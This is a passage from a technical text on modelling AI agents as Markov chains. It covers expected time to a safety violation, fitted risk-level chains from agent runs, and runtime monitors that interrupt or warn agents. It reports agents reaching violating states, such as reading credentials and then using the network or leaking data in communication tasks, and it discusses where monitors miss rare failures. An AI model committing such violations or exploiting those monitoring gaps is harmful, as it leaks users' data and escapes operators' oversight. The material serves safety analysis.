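A certificate can prove that the leaky agent will almost surely violate its requirement, but not how soon. The proof uses only the graph, while the waiting time depends on the probabilities. Starting in W, the agent takes 1,020 steps on average to reach V. If D leads to V with probability 0.0005 instead of 0.05, the probability of eventual violation is still 1, but the average rises to 102,000 steps. At one step per minute, these averages are 17 hours and 71 days.

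### The expected time

Let t_W and t_D be the expected numbers of steps until the agent reaches V from W and from D. Each equals one step plus the average of the expected times from the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The expected time from V is zero, so t_W = 1 + 0.98t_W + 0.02t_D and t_D = 1 + 0.95t_W. The first equation simplifies to t_W = 50 + t_D, where 50 is the average number of steps the agent spends in W before it slips. Substituting this into the second gives t_D = 970, so t_W = 1,020.

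The same calculation works for any chance s of slipping from W into D and any chance v of going from D to V, and it gives t_W = (1/s + 1)/v. A stay in W followed by a visit to D takes 1/s + 1 steps on average, and the agent makes an average of 1/v such rounds before reaching V. In the leaky version, that is 20 rounds of 51 steps each. If v is a hundred times smaller, the wait is a hundred times longer. The chance of slipping affects when a violation happens, though not whether it does. If s falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the expected wait rises from 1,020 to 2,020 steps.

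These equations make sense only if the violation is almost sure, so the graph analysis has to come first. In the sealed version they become t_W = 50 + t_D and t_D = 1 + t_W, which have no finite solution. In the parking version nine runs in ten never reach V, so the expected time to a violation is infinite, but the expected time to reach either V or P is 102 steps. If a violation is almost sure in a finite chain, the expected time is finite because the survival bound proved earlier shrinks geometrically. Summing that bound over all steps shows that the expected time is at most n/p_min^n, where n is the number of good states.

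### The matrix of expected visits

For larger chains it's easier to write the equations with a matrix. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among the good states. In the leaky version, the row for W is 0.98, 0.02 and the row for D is 0.95, 0. Starting from a given state, the probabilities of being in each good state after k steps without a violation are in that state's row of Q^k, so the sum of the row is the probability of surviving k steps.

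The expected time to a violation is the sum of the probabilities of surviving 0 steps, 1 step, 2 steps and so on, because each step the agent takes from a good state adds one to the count. These probabilities are the row sums of I, Q, Q² and so on, where I is the identity matrix, so the expected times are the row sums of N = I + Q + Q² + …. Multiplying this series by I − Q cancels every term except I, since Q^k tends to zero, and so N = (I − Q)^−1. N is called the fundamental matrix, and its entries are the expected numbers of visits to each state. *The Fundamental Matrix of a Finite Markov Chain* (Foti, 2013) gives the expected times as t = N1, where 1 is a column of ones.

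| Starting state | Expected steps in W | Expected steps in D | Expected steps until V |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1,000 | 20 | 1,020 |
| D | 950 | 20 | 970 |

Foti argues that Q^k tends to zero because every row of Q sums to less than 1, but the row for W sums to exactly 1, since an agent in W can't reach V in one step. The block argument gives the same conclusion without this assumption.

A program can solve the equations directly, or add up the series term by term and stop when the next term is very small. Stopping this way is risky, as it was for probabilities. Suppose an agent finishes its job on the first step in all but one run in ten million, and in that one run it gets stuck in a loop for ten billion steps on average. Its expected running time is 1,001 steps. But the first term of the series is 1 and the second is 0.0000001, so a program that stops when a term falls below a millionth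 reports about one step. *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains* (2024) notes that the model checkers Storm, PRISM and mcsta all use this kind of stopping rule, and that the result can be very far from the true value.

### How fast the survivors disappear

An operator can't learn much about a single run from the average. Starting in W, the leaky agent has a 9% chance of a violation within 100 steps and a 50% chance within about 707 steps, and 5% of runs go more than 3,000 steps without one.

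After the first few steps, each step multiplies the probability of survival by almost the same factor. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of Q, the largest number λ for which some nonzero row vector μ satisfies μQ = λμ. In the leaky version λ is about 0.99902, so a surviving agent has a chance of about 0.00098, or one in 1,019, of violating the requirement on the next step.

The eigenvalue λ is the probability of surviving each step when the starting state is drawn at random from μ, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. After one step, the probabilities of the good states are μQ = λμ, so their proportions are unchanged and their total has fallen from 1 to λ. The same happens at every later step, so the probability of surviving k steps is exactly λ^k. *Entropy of absorbed Markov chains* (2019) gives this as the basic property of μ, which is called the quasi-stationary distribution. For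 the leaky agent, μ puts 98.04% of the probability on W and 1.96% on D. Only D leads directly to V, so the risk per step is 0.0196 × 0.05, which is again 0.00098.

A real agent starts in a definite state, usually W, but its starting state soon stops affecting the rate at which runs fail. If every good state can reach every other, the surviving runs settle into the proportions given by μ wherever they started, according to a theorem in *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013). The probability of surviving k steps then approaches cλ^k, where c depends on the starting state. For the leaky agent, c is 1.001 from W and 0.952 from D, so about 5% fewer runs survive the early steps when the agent starts in the degraded state, and the failure rate afterwards is the same.

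*Network impact on persistence in a finite population dynamic diffusion model* (2014) adds the condition that the chain must not be periodic, meaning that its returns to a state must not be limited to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. It also gives a test for whether the rate is useful in practice. The ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest, both in absolute value, should be much smaller than the largest eigenvalue itself. In the leaky version this ratio is 0.019, so the rate is accurate after two or three steps.

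Biologists were interested in this long before computer scientists. *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025) traces the subject to Wright's work on gene frequencies in finite populations and Yaglom's on branching processes. Bartlett introduced the term "quasi-stationary distribution" for populations that are certain to die out but may take so long that their behaviour in the meantime is worth studying. Darroch and Seneta later proved that a finite chain has exactly one. The 2014 paper applies the idea to a plant variety that persists in a seed exchange network, where extinction is almost sure but can be unlikely within a realistic number of generations. A network with n members has 2^n states, so the researchers could not compute the eigenvalues for n above 10.

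### A very long wait without any rare transition

The long waits so far have come from rare transitions, but a chain can take extremely long to reach a violation even without them. Suppose there are n good states in a row. At each step the agent either advances to the next state or returns to the first, with probability 1/2 each, and advancing from the last state is the violation. This could describe an agent that does harm only if n checks in a row fail to stop the same plan, where each check has a 1/2 chance of stopping the plan and sending the agent back to the beginning.

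Let E_n be the expected number of steps to get through n states. The agent takes E_(n−1) steps on average to get through the first n − 1. Its next step sends it back to the start with probability 1/2. So E_n = E_(n−1) + 1 + E_n/2, or E_n = 2E_(n−1) + 2. Since E_0 = 0, this gives E_n = 2^(n+1) − 2.

For n = 5 the expected time is 62 steps. *Taskmaster and Markov chains* (2023) gets the same number by solving the matrix equations for a game where a contestant must flip five heads in a row. For n = 30 the expected time is 2,147,483,646 steps, which is 68 years at one step per second. If the checks fail independently, each extra check roughly doubles the expected time. The graph analysis still gives a violation probability of 1, and no transition in the chain has a probability below 1/2.

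This chain also shows why the general bound on the expected time has to be so large. For n = 30 and p_min = 1/2, the bound n/p_min^n is about 32 billion steps, only 15 times this chain's actual expected time. An analyst who knows only the number of good states and the smallest transition probability can't give a much smaller bound, because the chain might be this one.

### When success and failure are the only endings

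To apply these formulas to a real agent, an analyst has to estimate the transition probabilities from recorded runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does this for LLM agents with a program called TraceToChain. As described earlier, the paper assumes that every run ends in success or fatal failure, which means that the largest eigenvalue of Q is below 1. The program's smoothing guarantees that the fitted chain meets this assumption whatever the recordings contain, so the fitted chain is no evidence that the agent's runs all end.

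The recordings can show how the runs divide between the two endings and how quickly they get there. The paper calculates both for seven agent frameworks, which are ways of organising a language model's reasoning and tool use. It takes the transition probabilities from public summaries of MAST, a study of how multi-agent systems fail.

| Framework | Runs that end in success | Largest eigenvalue of Q | Steps until the chance of success is within 0.01 of its final value |
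|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | 45% | 0.442 | 5 |
| AutoGPT | 39% | 0.370 | 4 |
| AgentBench | 33% | 0.654 | 9 |
| BabyAGI | 29% | 0.656 | 8 |
| Reflexion | 7% | 0.636 | 5 |
| CoT agent | 7% | 0.526 | 3 |
| ReAct | 6% | 0.509 | 3 |

The eigenvalue and the success share measure different things. BabyAGI and Reflexion have nearly the same eigenvalue, but BabyAGI succeeds four times as often. Runs are also short in all seven chains. Even with an eigenvalue of 0.656, the probability that a run is still going falls by about a third at each step, so few runs last beyond ten steps. Dar (2026) notes in *Taxi*, a report on software for analysing agent logs, that agents now run for hours or days.

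The paper presents these figures as an illustration, and there is good reason not to rely on them. Another of its tables lists six states for ReAct, with the chances of ending in success and in failure at the next step. Of the runs that end from a given state, between 29% and 51% succeed, depending on the state. The overall success share is a weighted average of these percentages, so it should lie in the same range, not at 6%. The chance of not ending at the next step is between 0.84 and 0.89 in each state, so the largest eigenvalue must also lie between those values, but 0.509 does not. If the six states are the whole chain, the two tables describe different chains for the same framework.

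The researchers tested the fit more carefully. For each framework, they generated 400 artificial runs from a known absorbing chain, added noise, and cut about 5% of the runs short. They fitted a chain to half of the runs and used it to predict how soon the other half would succeed. The predicted probability of success by a given step differed from the observed frequency by at most 0.053. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between two distributions, found no significant difference for any of the seven frameworks, with p-values of at least 0.776. This shows that the program can recover an absorbing chain from runs generated by one, but not that real agents behave like absorbing chains, as the researchers acknowledge. They leave tests on real recordings from two public benchmarks for later.

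They also tested whether their checks would detect longer memory, using 15 sets of runs in which the next step depended partly on the last two states. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the success times accepted the fitted chain for all 15 sets, but the Akaike information criterion, used to compare one-step with two-step memory, rejected it for all 15. So a fitted chain can reproduce the distribution of success times and still be wrong about how the agent behaves from one step to the next.

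### An agent that never finishes

In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) fitted a chain whose only absorbing state is bad. They ran the language model Claude Sonnet in a simulated environment on 40 tasks covering data handling, system administration, communication and debugging. They recorded 357 runs with 2,947 steps in total. The runs lasted from 2 to 25 steps, with a mean of 8.3.

After each step they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful tool it had used so far, and whether its latest action could be undone. Twelve rules turn these three facts into one of five risk levels. For example, an agent that has read credentials is at the level "elevated". If it has also used the network and its latest action can't be undone, its level is "violated", which is permanent in the model. They estimated the transition probabilities from 285 of the runs.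 The last column of the table gives the results of applying the equations for the expected time to their published, rounded probabilities.

| From | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated | Expected steps to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – | 14.2 |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 11.0 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 14.3 |
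| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 | 14.3 |

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that the probability of eventual violation is 1 from every level, so every agent left unsupervised will eventually violate safety. The probability is 1 because every good level has some chance of leading upwards and the model has no state for a finished task, which makes "violated" the only bottom component. Dhodapkar and Pishori instead attribute the result to the fact that the agent's exposure to data and tools can only go up, but that isn't sufficient, because an agent whose risk never falls could still stay at "critical" forever. Of the 357 runs, 186 contained a violation, and the chain cannot represent the other 171, which ended without one. With a "finished" state it would resemble the parking version, and the probability of eventual violation would be below 1. Dhodapkar and Pishori caution that the result applies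 only to agents that operate indefinitely, and that for agents that complete their tasks and stop, the useful figure is the risk within the expected length of the task.

The risk of a violation within five steps is more informative, and it depends heavily on the task. In communication tasks it is 85.1% starting from "mild" and 96.9% starting from "elevated". In data handling it is between 56% and 67% from every level, and in system administration and debugging it is below 5%. Pooling all the tasks gives 29.5% from "critical", which is far too high for the technical tasks and far too low for the others.

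The long-run rate has the same problem. No level leads back to a lower one, so the eigenvalues of Q are the chances of staying at each level, and the largest is the 0.93 for "critical". In the pooled chain, an agent that has gone a long time without a violation has a 7% chance of one at each step. But a run that long without a violation is probably on a technical task, where the risk is much lower. The rate is also an extrapolation, since no recorded run lasted longer than 25 steps.

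The violation counts may be too high. The labelling mostly depends on which tools the agent uses and which files it reads, so an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email can be counted as leaking data even if it removed the personal details first. All 100 communication runs counted as violations.

The chain was still useful as an alarm. Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain for each type of task and raised an alarm when the predicted risk exceeded a threshold. On 72 held-out runs, the alarm caught 36 of the 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps ahead, and went off in 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms.

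### Thirty runs per task

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a fitted chain to decide when to interrupt an agent. Experts choose a few yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and each combination of answers is a state. At each step, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards and intervenes when this falls below a threshold.

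A monitor that computes the probability of staying safe forever can distinguish between states only if some runs end safely, for example when a car reaches its destination. In the leaky version that probability is 0 in both W and D, so the alarm would go off at the first step whatever the threshold. A monitor can avoid this by looking only a limited number of steps ahead, and Wang and colleagues allow for a limited horizon where it is needed.

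They tested the monitor on household tasks, where the language model GPT-4o-mini controlled a simulated robot, and on the Apollo self-driving system, which doesn't use a language model. They learned a chain for each task or traffic scenario from 30 runs, which they note is too few for a statistical guarantee. To be 95% confident that an estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one, they would have needed between 185 and 1,016 runs in driving, for a guarantee that covers only the question the monitor is used to answer. In the household tasks they would have needed between 530 and 100,000 runs, for a guarantee that covers many questions at once.

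Slow chains are especially hard to learn. In the driving data, the car stays in the same state with probability above 99.9% at each step, and each move to a different state has a probability below 0.00001. When a chain visits a state many times before it leaves, a small error in the estimated chance of leaving greatly changes the forecast. In the leaky version, reducing the chance of going from D to V from 0.05 to 0.04 raises the expected wait from 1,020 steps to 1,275. Wang and colleagues' measure of this sensitivity is between 1 and 481 for the household chains and between 10 million and 100 million for the driving chains. For driving, they therefore gave up the stronger guarantee, which would have required an impractical number of runs.

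The monitor reduced unsafe behaviour, but the household agent also completed fewer tasks. Without the monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of its tasks. Stopping the agent whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.60% and completed tasks to 10.42%. Warning the agent instead reduced them to 14.07% and 47.74%.

In driving scenarios, a threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came with a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so an operator could not use its alarms to judge how soon a violation would come.

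### Is the last step enough?

All the waiting times in this section assume that the next state depends only on the present one. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested this assumption and rejected it (p < 0.001). A chain that used only the current risk level predicted the next level correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for one that used the last two levels and 83.6% for the last three. But an alarm based on the last two levels caught the same number of violations, with the same number of false alarms, as one based on the current level alone.

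The same issue arises with real recordings from many different agents. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) studied twelve public collections of agent runs, covering tasks such as programming, web browsing and customer service. They used the agent's last action as the state, which gave chains with between 7 and 43 states. Knowing only the last action gave 83% to 99% of the best available method's improvement over random guessing in predicting the next action.

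Predicting failure was much harder. Cho and colleagues applied ProbGuard's method to five of the collections, again with the last action as the state, because nobody had written expert yes-or-no facts for these agents. They measured how often the method gave a higher risk to a failed run than to a successful one, where guessing would score 0.5. It averaged 0.641, even though they reported only the best of 20 settings for each collection. Their own method, which also uses details such as message lengths and error rates at each state, scored 0.817. Although they were comparing a rival's method with their own, they gave the rival's method several advantages.

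A chain can therefore predict an agent's next action well but predict poorly whether the run will fail. Predicting the next action mostly requires knowing the agent's routine, but the expected time to a violation depends on the few transitions out of that routine, which appear least often in the recordings.

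## What if an impossible transition is only very rare?

A transition that never appears in an agent's recorded runs may be impossible, or it may be so rare that nobody has seen it yet. If the agent runs forever, this difference can determine whether it eventually violates its requirement. The sealed agent never does, because it always recovers from D. If recovery failed once in a trillion visits to D, and each failure led to V, the agent would violate its requirement almost surely, after an average of about 51 trillion steps, or 97 million years at one step per minute.

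### The jump at zero

Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, gives a two-state example of this jump. States A and B each lead only to themselves, so a system that starts in A never reaches B. If the system instead moves from A to B with probability ε > 0 at each step, it eventually reaches B with probability 1, however small ε is.

This jump appears only when the number of steps has no limit, because any nonzero risk per visit adds up to a large risk over enough visits. At one step per minute, the sealed agent visits D about 10,300 times a year. With a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure per visit, its risk of a violation within the year is about one in 100 million. An operator who plans to run the agent for a year can ignore the difference between that risk and zero.

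A very rare extra arrow can greatly change the probability of eventual violation only if it leads out of a bottom component, because that is where the system spends unlimited time. Suppose the leaky agent has a one-in-a-trillion chance of going from D to P, where it is switched off for good. The probability of eventual violation is then strictly between 0 and 1, so the qualitative answer has changed. But the agent visits D only 20 times on average, so the chance that it ever takes the new arrow is about 20 in a trillion. An analyst looking for missing arrows should therefore start with the good bottom components.

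### When the possible transitions are the same

Chatterjee proves that the probability can't jump between two models with the same supports, meaning that exactly the same transitions are possible in both. Let n be the number of states, d the largest difference between corresponding transition probabilities, and p_min the smallest positive transition probability in either model. For any requirement that a finite automaton can express, the probabilities of meeting it differ by at most (1 + d/p_min)^(2n) − 1. This bound shrinks to zero as d does. The theorem also holds for the best probability that a policy can achieve in an MDP, and for two-player games.

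The proof uses a classical formula by Freidlin and Wentzell, which expresses the probability of leaving a set of states at a particular point as a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities. In the parking version, for example, the ratio is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45). The polynomials have no negative coefficients and their degree is at most n. If each transition probability changes by a factor of at most 1 + d/p_min, each polynomial changes by a factor of at most (1 + d/p_min)^n, and their ratio by a factor of at most (1 + d/p_min)^(2n). Since the probability of leaving at that point is at most 1, it changes by at most (1 + d/p_min)^(2n) − 1.

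With 10 states, a p_min of 0.01 and estimates that are off by at most 0.0001, the bound is 0.22. The actual change is often much smaller. If we raise the chance of going from D to V in the parking version from 0.05 to 0.051, and lower the chance of going to P by the same amount, the probability of a violation rises from 0.1 to 0.102, while the bound for a change of this size is 0.48.

For small errors the bound is roughly 2nd/p_min, and Chatterjee shows that any bound must grow with n. A random walk shows why. A walker starts in the middle of a row of 101 positions, steps left or right with probability 1/2 each, and stops at either end. Raising the chance of stepping right to 0.501 increases the chance of finishing at the right end from 0.5 to 0.55, because the small advantage accumulates over many steps.

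The errors also have to be small compared with p_min. Suppose we estimate that D leads to V and to P with probability one in a million each, and otherwise to W. The probability of eventual violation is then 1/2. If the true chance of going to V is two in a million, the probability of eventual violation is actually 2/3, so an error of one in a million in one estimate has changed the answer by 1/6.

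If the estimated and real models have the same supports, a policy that is optimal in the estimated model is also nearly optimal in the real one, as long as it is memoryless and makes no random choices. With 10 states and a p_min of 0.01, Chatterjee's bound guarantees that the policy is within 0.1 of the best possible probability if the estimates are accurate to about 0.000012.

### Policies that never rule out an action

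Many learned policies give every action a nonzero probability. A softmax policy, for example, assigns each action a score and chooses it with probability proportional to e raised to that score, which is always positive. Language models choose each piece of text this way. If an agent uses such a policy in an MDP, every arrow of the MDP is also an arrow of the resulting Markov chain.

Suppose the agent in the running example retries in D with probability 0.01, parks with probability 0.99, and always resumes work. Each visit to D leads to V with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so the agent visits D 2,000 times on average before a violation. It spends an average of 100,000 steps in W, 2,000 in D and 1,980 in P, which makes 103,980 steps, or 72 days at one step per minute. The violation is almost sure, although a safe policy exists and the agent follows it on 99% of its visits to D. Training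 that reduced the chance of a retry to one in a billion would lengthen the average time to a violation to about a trillion steps, but the violation would still be almost sure.

If the agent can't resume work after parking, the same policy is fairly safe. The agent usually moves to P on its first visit to D and stays there, so the probability of eventual violation is 0.0005/(0.0005 + 0.99), or about one in 2,000. A policy that never rules out an action is dangerous mainly for an agent that keeps returning to the same decision.

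Some programs discard the least likely pieces of text before sampling, which sets their probabilities to exactly zero. The discarded pieces depend on the input, so an analyst can't easily tell which arrows disappear. A filter outside the policy that blocks "retry" removes the arrow for every input.

Modellers can cause the same effect by accident when they add noise to a model. Christ and Yannakakis (2022), in *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*, study how long policy iteration takes when noise slightly changes the numbers in an MDP. They change only the probabilities that are already above zero. They note that "the problem has disappeared" if the zeros change too, because every state can then lead to every other and every policy reaches the target with probability 1.

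Adding a small constant to every transition count also removes the zeros, as it did in the fitted chains described earlier. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) does this on purpose, because its method needs every estimated transition probability to be positive.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose the agent has retried N times without a violation. If the chance of a violation on each retry is v, the probability of N clean retries is (1 − v)^N. This falls to 5% when v is about 3/N, so an analyst can be 95% confident that v is below about 3/N. This limit is 0.003 after 1,000 clean retries and 0.000003 after a million, but no number of clean retries brings it to zero.

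The limit is useful for the near future. After 1,000 clean retries, the risk over the next ten is at most about 3%. But if v is at the limit, the chance of at least one violation in the next 1,000 retries is 95%. A clean record therefore gives no useful limit on the risk over a period as long as the record itself, or over all time.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a coin that is tossed forever. The probability that it eventually lands heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 otherwise, and we cannot determine which from any finite run of tails.

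An analyst can also estimate the probability that the next transition will be one not yet seen. *Just Wing It* (2024) describes a method by Good, also attributed to Turing, which divides the number of items that have occurred exactly once by the length of the record. If three transitions have occurred once each in 1,000 steps, the estimate is 0.003. If every recorded transition has occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, but a rare transition may still be missing from the record.

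### Why no fixed amount of data is enough

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved a general theorem about how this difficulty affects learning. Suppose an agent in state g has two actions but doesn't know which is which. One leads to a good state h with probability p, the other leads to a bad state q with probability p, and each otherwise leaves the agent in g.

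The two actions look identical to the agent until it has left g at least once, so until then it can only guess. It stays in g for N tries with probability (1 − p)^N, and however it guesses, it is wrong at least half the time under one of the two possible arrangements. To be wrong with probability at most δ, the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) tries. For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 tries if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so it can't tell how many tries are enough.

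The same argument works whether the agent's goal is to reach h or to avoid q forever. Yang and colleagues extend it to every temporal-logic requirement that no fixed number of steps can settle. For these, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the model and the desired accuracy. Such a guarantee is possible for "no violation in the first 100 steps" but not for "no violation ever". Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms on the example with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell.

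Yang and colleagues list several ways around the theorem. One can limit the requirement to a fixed number of steps, accept whatever guarantee the data support, weaken the requirement, or assume more about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) assumes more about the environment. Its algorithm requires the analyst to supply a number of steps within which the system's long-run behaviour has probably become visible, and it then judges runs of that length. If a failure happens once in a trillion visits, that number is in the trillions, so an analyst who could supply it would already know about the failure.

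### Assuming a smallest probability

An analyst who knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least some p_min can draw conclusions from transitions that didn't happen. Daca and colleagues use this to detect bottom components while the system runs.

Suppose the analyst knows that p_min is at least 0.01 and has watched the sealed agent move only between W and D. If {W, D} weren't a bottom component, some arrow would lead out of it with probability at least 0.01. The chance that the agent would leave each state k times without taking that arrow is at most (1 − p_min)^k, which is 0.7% for k = 500. The agent is in D about once every 51 steps, so 500 departures from each state take about 25,500 steps. If p_min is one in a million, the same confidence takes about 255 million steps, or 485 years at one step per minute.

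A run may stay in one set of states for a while and then move to another, and each set looks like a bottom component until the run leaves it. Daca and colleagues therefore count only the visits made after a set starts to look like a bottom component, and they require more visits for each new candidate. This keeps the total probability of a mistake below the chosen limit. The number of visits needed for a given candidate doesn't depend on the size of the model, whereas earlier limits on the length of the runs grew exponentially with the number of states.

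Kueffner and colleagues describe a way to learn the whole graph of an MDP from samples. For each action in each state, they estimate a lower bound on the probability of each observed outcome. When these bounds add up to more than 1 − p_min, no unseen outcome is possible. For example, after 299 retries that all led back to W, we can be 95% confident that the probability of returning to W is above 0.99. If p_min is 0.01, we can be equally confident that no other outcome is possible. An analyst can use part of the permitted error for learning the graph and the rest for estimating the probabilities.

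*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the same kind of bound when it searches for end components in a partly explored MDP. The search is deterministic, so it can go wrong only if the explored part is still missing a transition. The method guarantees a policy that becomes optimal in the limit, which is weaker than a guarantee after a known number of samples.

| What the analyst knows | What finite data can show about eventual violation |
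|---|---|
| The graph and the probabilities | No data needed |
| The graph only | The graph gives the qualitative answers, and data give estimates of the values |
| Only a lower limit p_min | The graph with high confidence, and then the values |
| Neither | No general guarantee |

Kueffner and colleagues add two conditions for all of these methods. The analyst must know which actions are available in each state, since one unseen action can change the answer completely. The analyst must also be able to see which state the system is in, and this condition can fail for an agent that may not detect that it is degraded.

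They also found a statistical mistake in most earlier work of this kind. Programs collected samples, computed a confidence interval, and collected more if it was too wide. Each interval was valid by itself, but repeating the check made a program more likely to stop when the result was misleading. Operators who monitor an agent continuously and use the data to decide when to stop testing face the same problem. A confidence sequence avoids it by giving a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated probability, however long sampling continues. Their implementation needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

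All of this depends on knowing p_min, which data can't establish. Daca and colleagues mention chemical reactions, where scientists usually know limits on the reaction rates, and models written in a modelling language, where the program text contains the probabilities. There is no similar source for a language model, whose softmax can give an action a probability of one in a trillion as easily as one in ten. Assuming a p_min of 0.0001 for such an agent means assuming that it has no rarer behaviour, when the analyst wanted to find out whether it does.

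### Certain failure is easier to prove than safety

Seeing the system take a transition proves that the transition exists, so one observed violation proves that the probability of eventual violation is above zero. No amount of observation alone can establish that this probability is zero.

Observation can sometimes prove that a violation is almost sure. Suppose the analyst has a complete list of the states, knows that the system is a finite Markov chain, and has seen a route to a bad state from every good state. Unseen transitions can't remove these routes and can lead only to states on the list, so a violation is almost sure whatever they are. For the leaky agent, seeing one slip from W to D and one failed retry is enough, provided that W, D and V are the only states.

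The analyst can't know in advance how long it will take to see these transitions. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla prove this in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) for a fixed policy and a target set of states, here the bad ones. They look for a certificate that gives each state a number that falls on average by at least some fixed amount per step until the system reaches the target. The expected time to a violation is such a number. For the leaky agent, it is 1,020 in W, 970 in D and 0 in V, and it falls by exactly 1 per step on average.

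In the counterexample, the only transition to the target has probability ε, so the learner needs roughly 3/ε samples to see it with 95% probability. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples calculated only from the number of states, the number of actions and the permitted error is always enough to find a certificate, or to check one that somebody else proposes.

A learner that knows p_min can estimate the model, compute the expected times in it, and use them as a certificate for the real system. Let B be the largest expected time and η the sum of all the errors in the transition probabilities. These errors reduce the certificate's average fall per step by at most Bη, so the certificate remains valid if η is below 1/B, which is about 0.001 in the leaky version. A learner that doesn't know B has to use a worst-case limit on η of (p_min/2)^D*/D*, where D* is the largest number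 of steps in any state's shortest route to the target. In the leaky version this limit is 0.00005. The number of samples in Akshay and colleagues' guarantee grows exponentially with D*, and they leave open whether this is necessary.

The limit seems very cautious. The certificate stayed valid in all seven test models with known errors, including three where the condition on η failed. One model had 100 states and an expected time of about 10,667 steps. Its errors were more than 100 times the theorem's limit, but the average fall per step was still at least 0.958.

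The rank certificates described earlier avoid this problem because they use only the arrows, so errors in the estimated probabilities can't make them invalid. But the numerical certificate also gives an upper limit on the expected time to the target.

### When only a range is known

Sometimes an analyst knows only that a transition probability lies in some interval. *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval Markov Chains* (Sproston, 2018) shows that the certainty of reaching a bad state can depend on whether the interval includes zero and whether the probability may change over time. The table applies this to the leaky agent, which goes from D to V with probability v and otherwise returns to W.

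| What is known about v | Possible probabilities of eventual violation |
|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.05, and constant | 0 or 1 |
| Above 0 and at most 0.05, and constant | 1 |
| Above 0 and at most 0.05, but may change at every visit | Anything above 0, up to 1 |
| From 0.001 to 0.05, and may change at every visit | 1 |

The third row is possible because the risk can shrink towards zero, as it did for the agent whose engineers patched it after every visit to D. Sproston gives polynomial-time algorithms that decide whether the smallest and largest probabilities of reaching a target are 0 or 1, both when the unknown probabilities are constant and when they may change.

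If the range for a transition probability includes zero, there may be no worst case. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe a system that moves to a target with probability p and to a safe dead end with probability p², and otherwise stays where it is. The probability of reaching the target is 1/(1 + p), which is 0.91 for p = 0.1 and 0.999 for p = 0.001. It approaches 1 as p shrinks, but at p = 0 it is 0 because the system never moves.

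Meggendorfer and colleagues therefore assume constant support, meaning that the possible outcomes of every action are known and only their probabilities are uncertain. If each range also includes its endpoints, a worst case always exists, and it makes no difference whether the probabilities can change over time. The environment can't change which end components exist, so a program can merge them as in an ordinary MDP. Without constant support, the environment may be able to confine the agent to part of an end component by setting some probabilities to zero.

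Recent work has begun to drop the assumption that the set of possible transitions is fixed. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for deciding whether an agent can meet a requirement with probability 1 while an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from given sets. The paper tests the method on models with up to thousands of states. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* computes exact values in the same setting, whereas the closest earlier work on temporal-logic requirements had assumed constant support. These methods are useful when the analyst can say which transitions are in doubt, but they can't find transitions the analyst hasn't thought of.

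### Who can say that a transition is impossible?

Chatterjee argues that designers often know which transitions are possible and estimate only their probabilities, because they typically know which of a system's variables can change in a given state. Christ and Yannakakis make a similar point about MDPs, where the application usually determines what can follow an action. If the designers are right about which transitions are possible, the estimated model has the same graph as the real system, its qualitative answers are exact, and small errors in the probabilities change the values only slightly.

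This is a good argument when program code enforces the restriction. Suppose the program that runs the agent accepts only fixed commands and never passes on "retry" when the agent is in D. An engineer can check this by reading the code, or prove it, without records of past runs. Other transitions are impossible by definition. Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a chain to an agent's risk levels and defined the level "violated" as permanent. But their published probability of 0.00 for going from "mild" to "critical" is a rounded estimate, so the move may well be possible.

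Even then, the guarantee covers only the program as written. A bug in a library, a hardware fault or an engineer who changes a setting can also move the system between states. These events are rare, and designers reasonably leave most of them out of the graph. But if the system runs indefinitely, an omitted one-in-a-trillion event can affect the outcome more than everything in the model.

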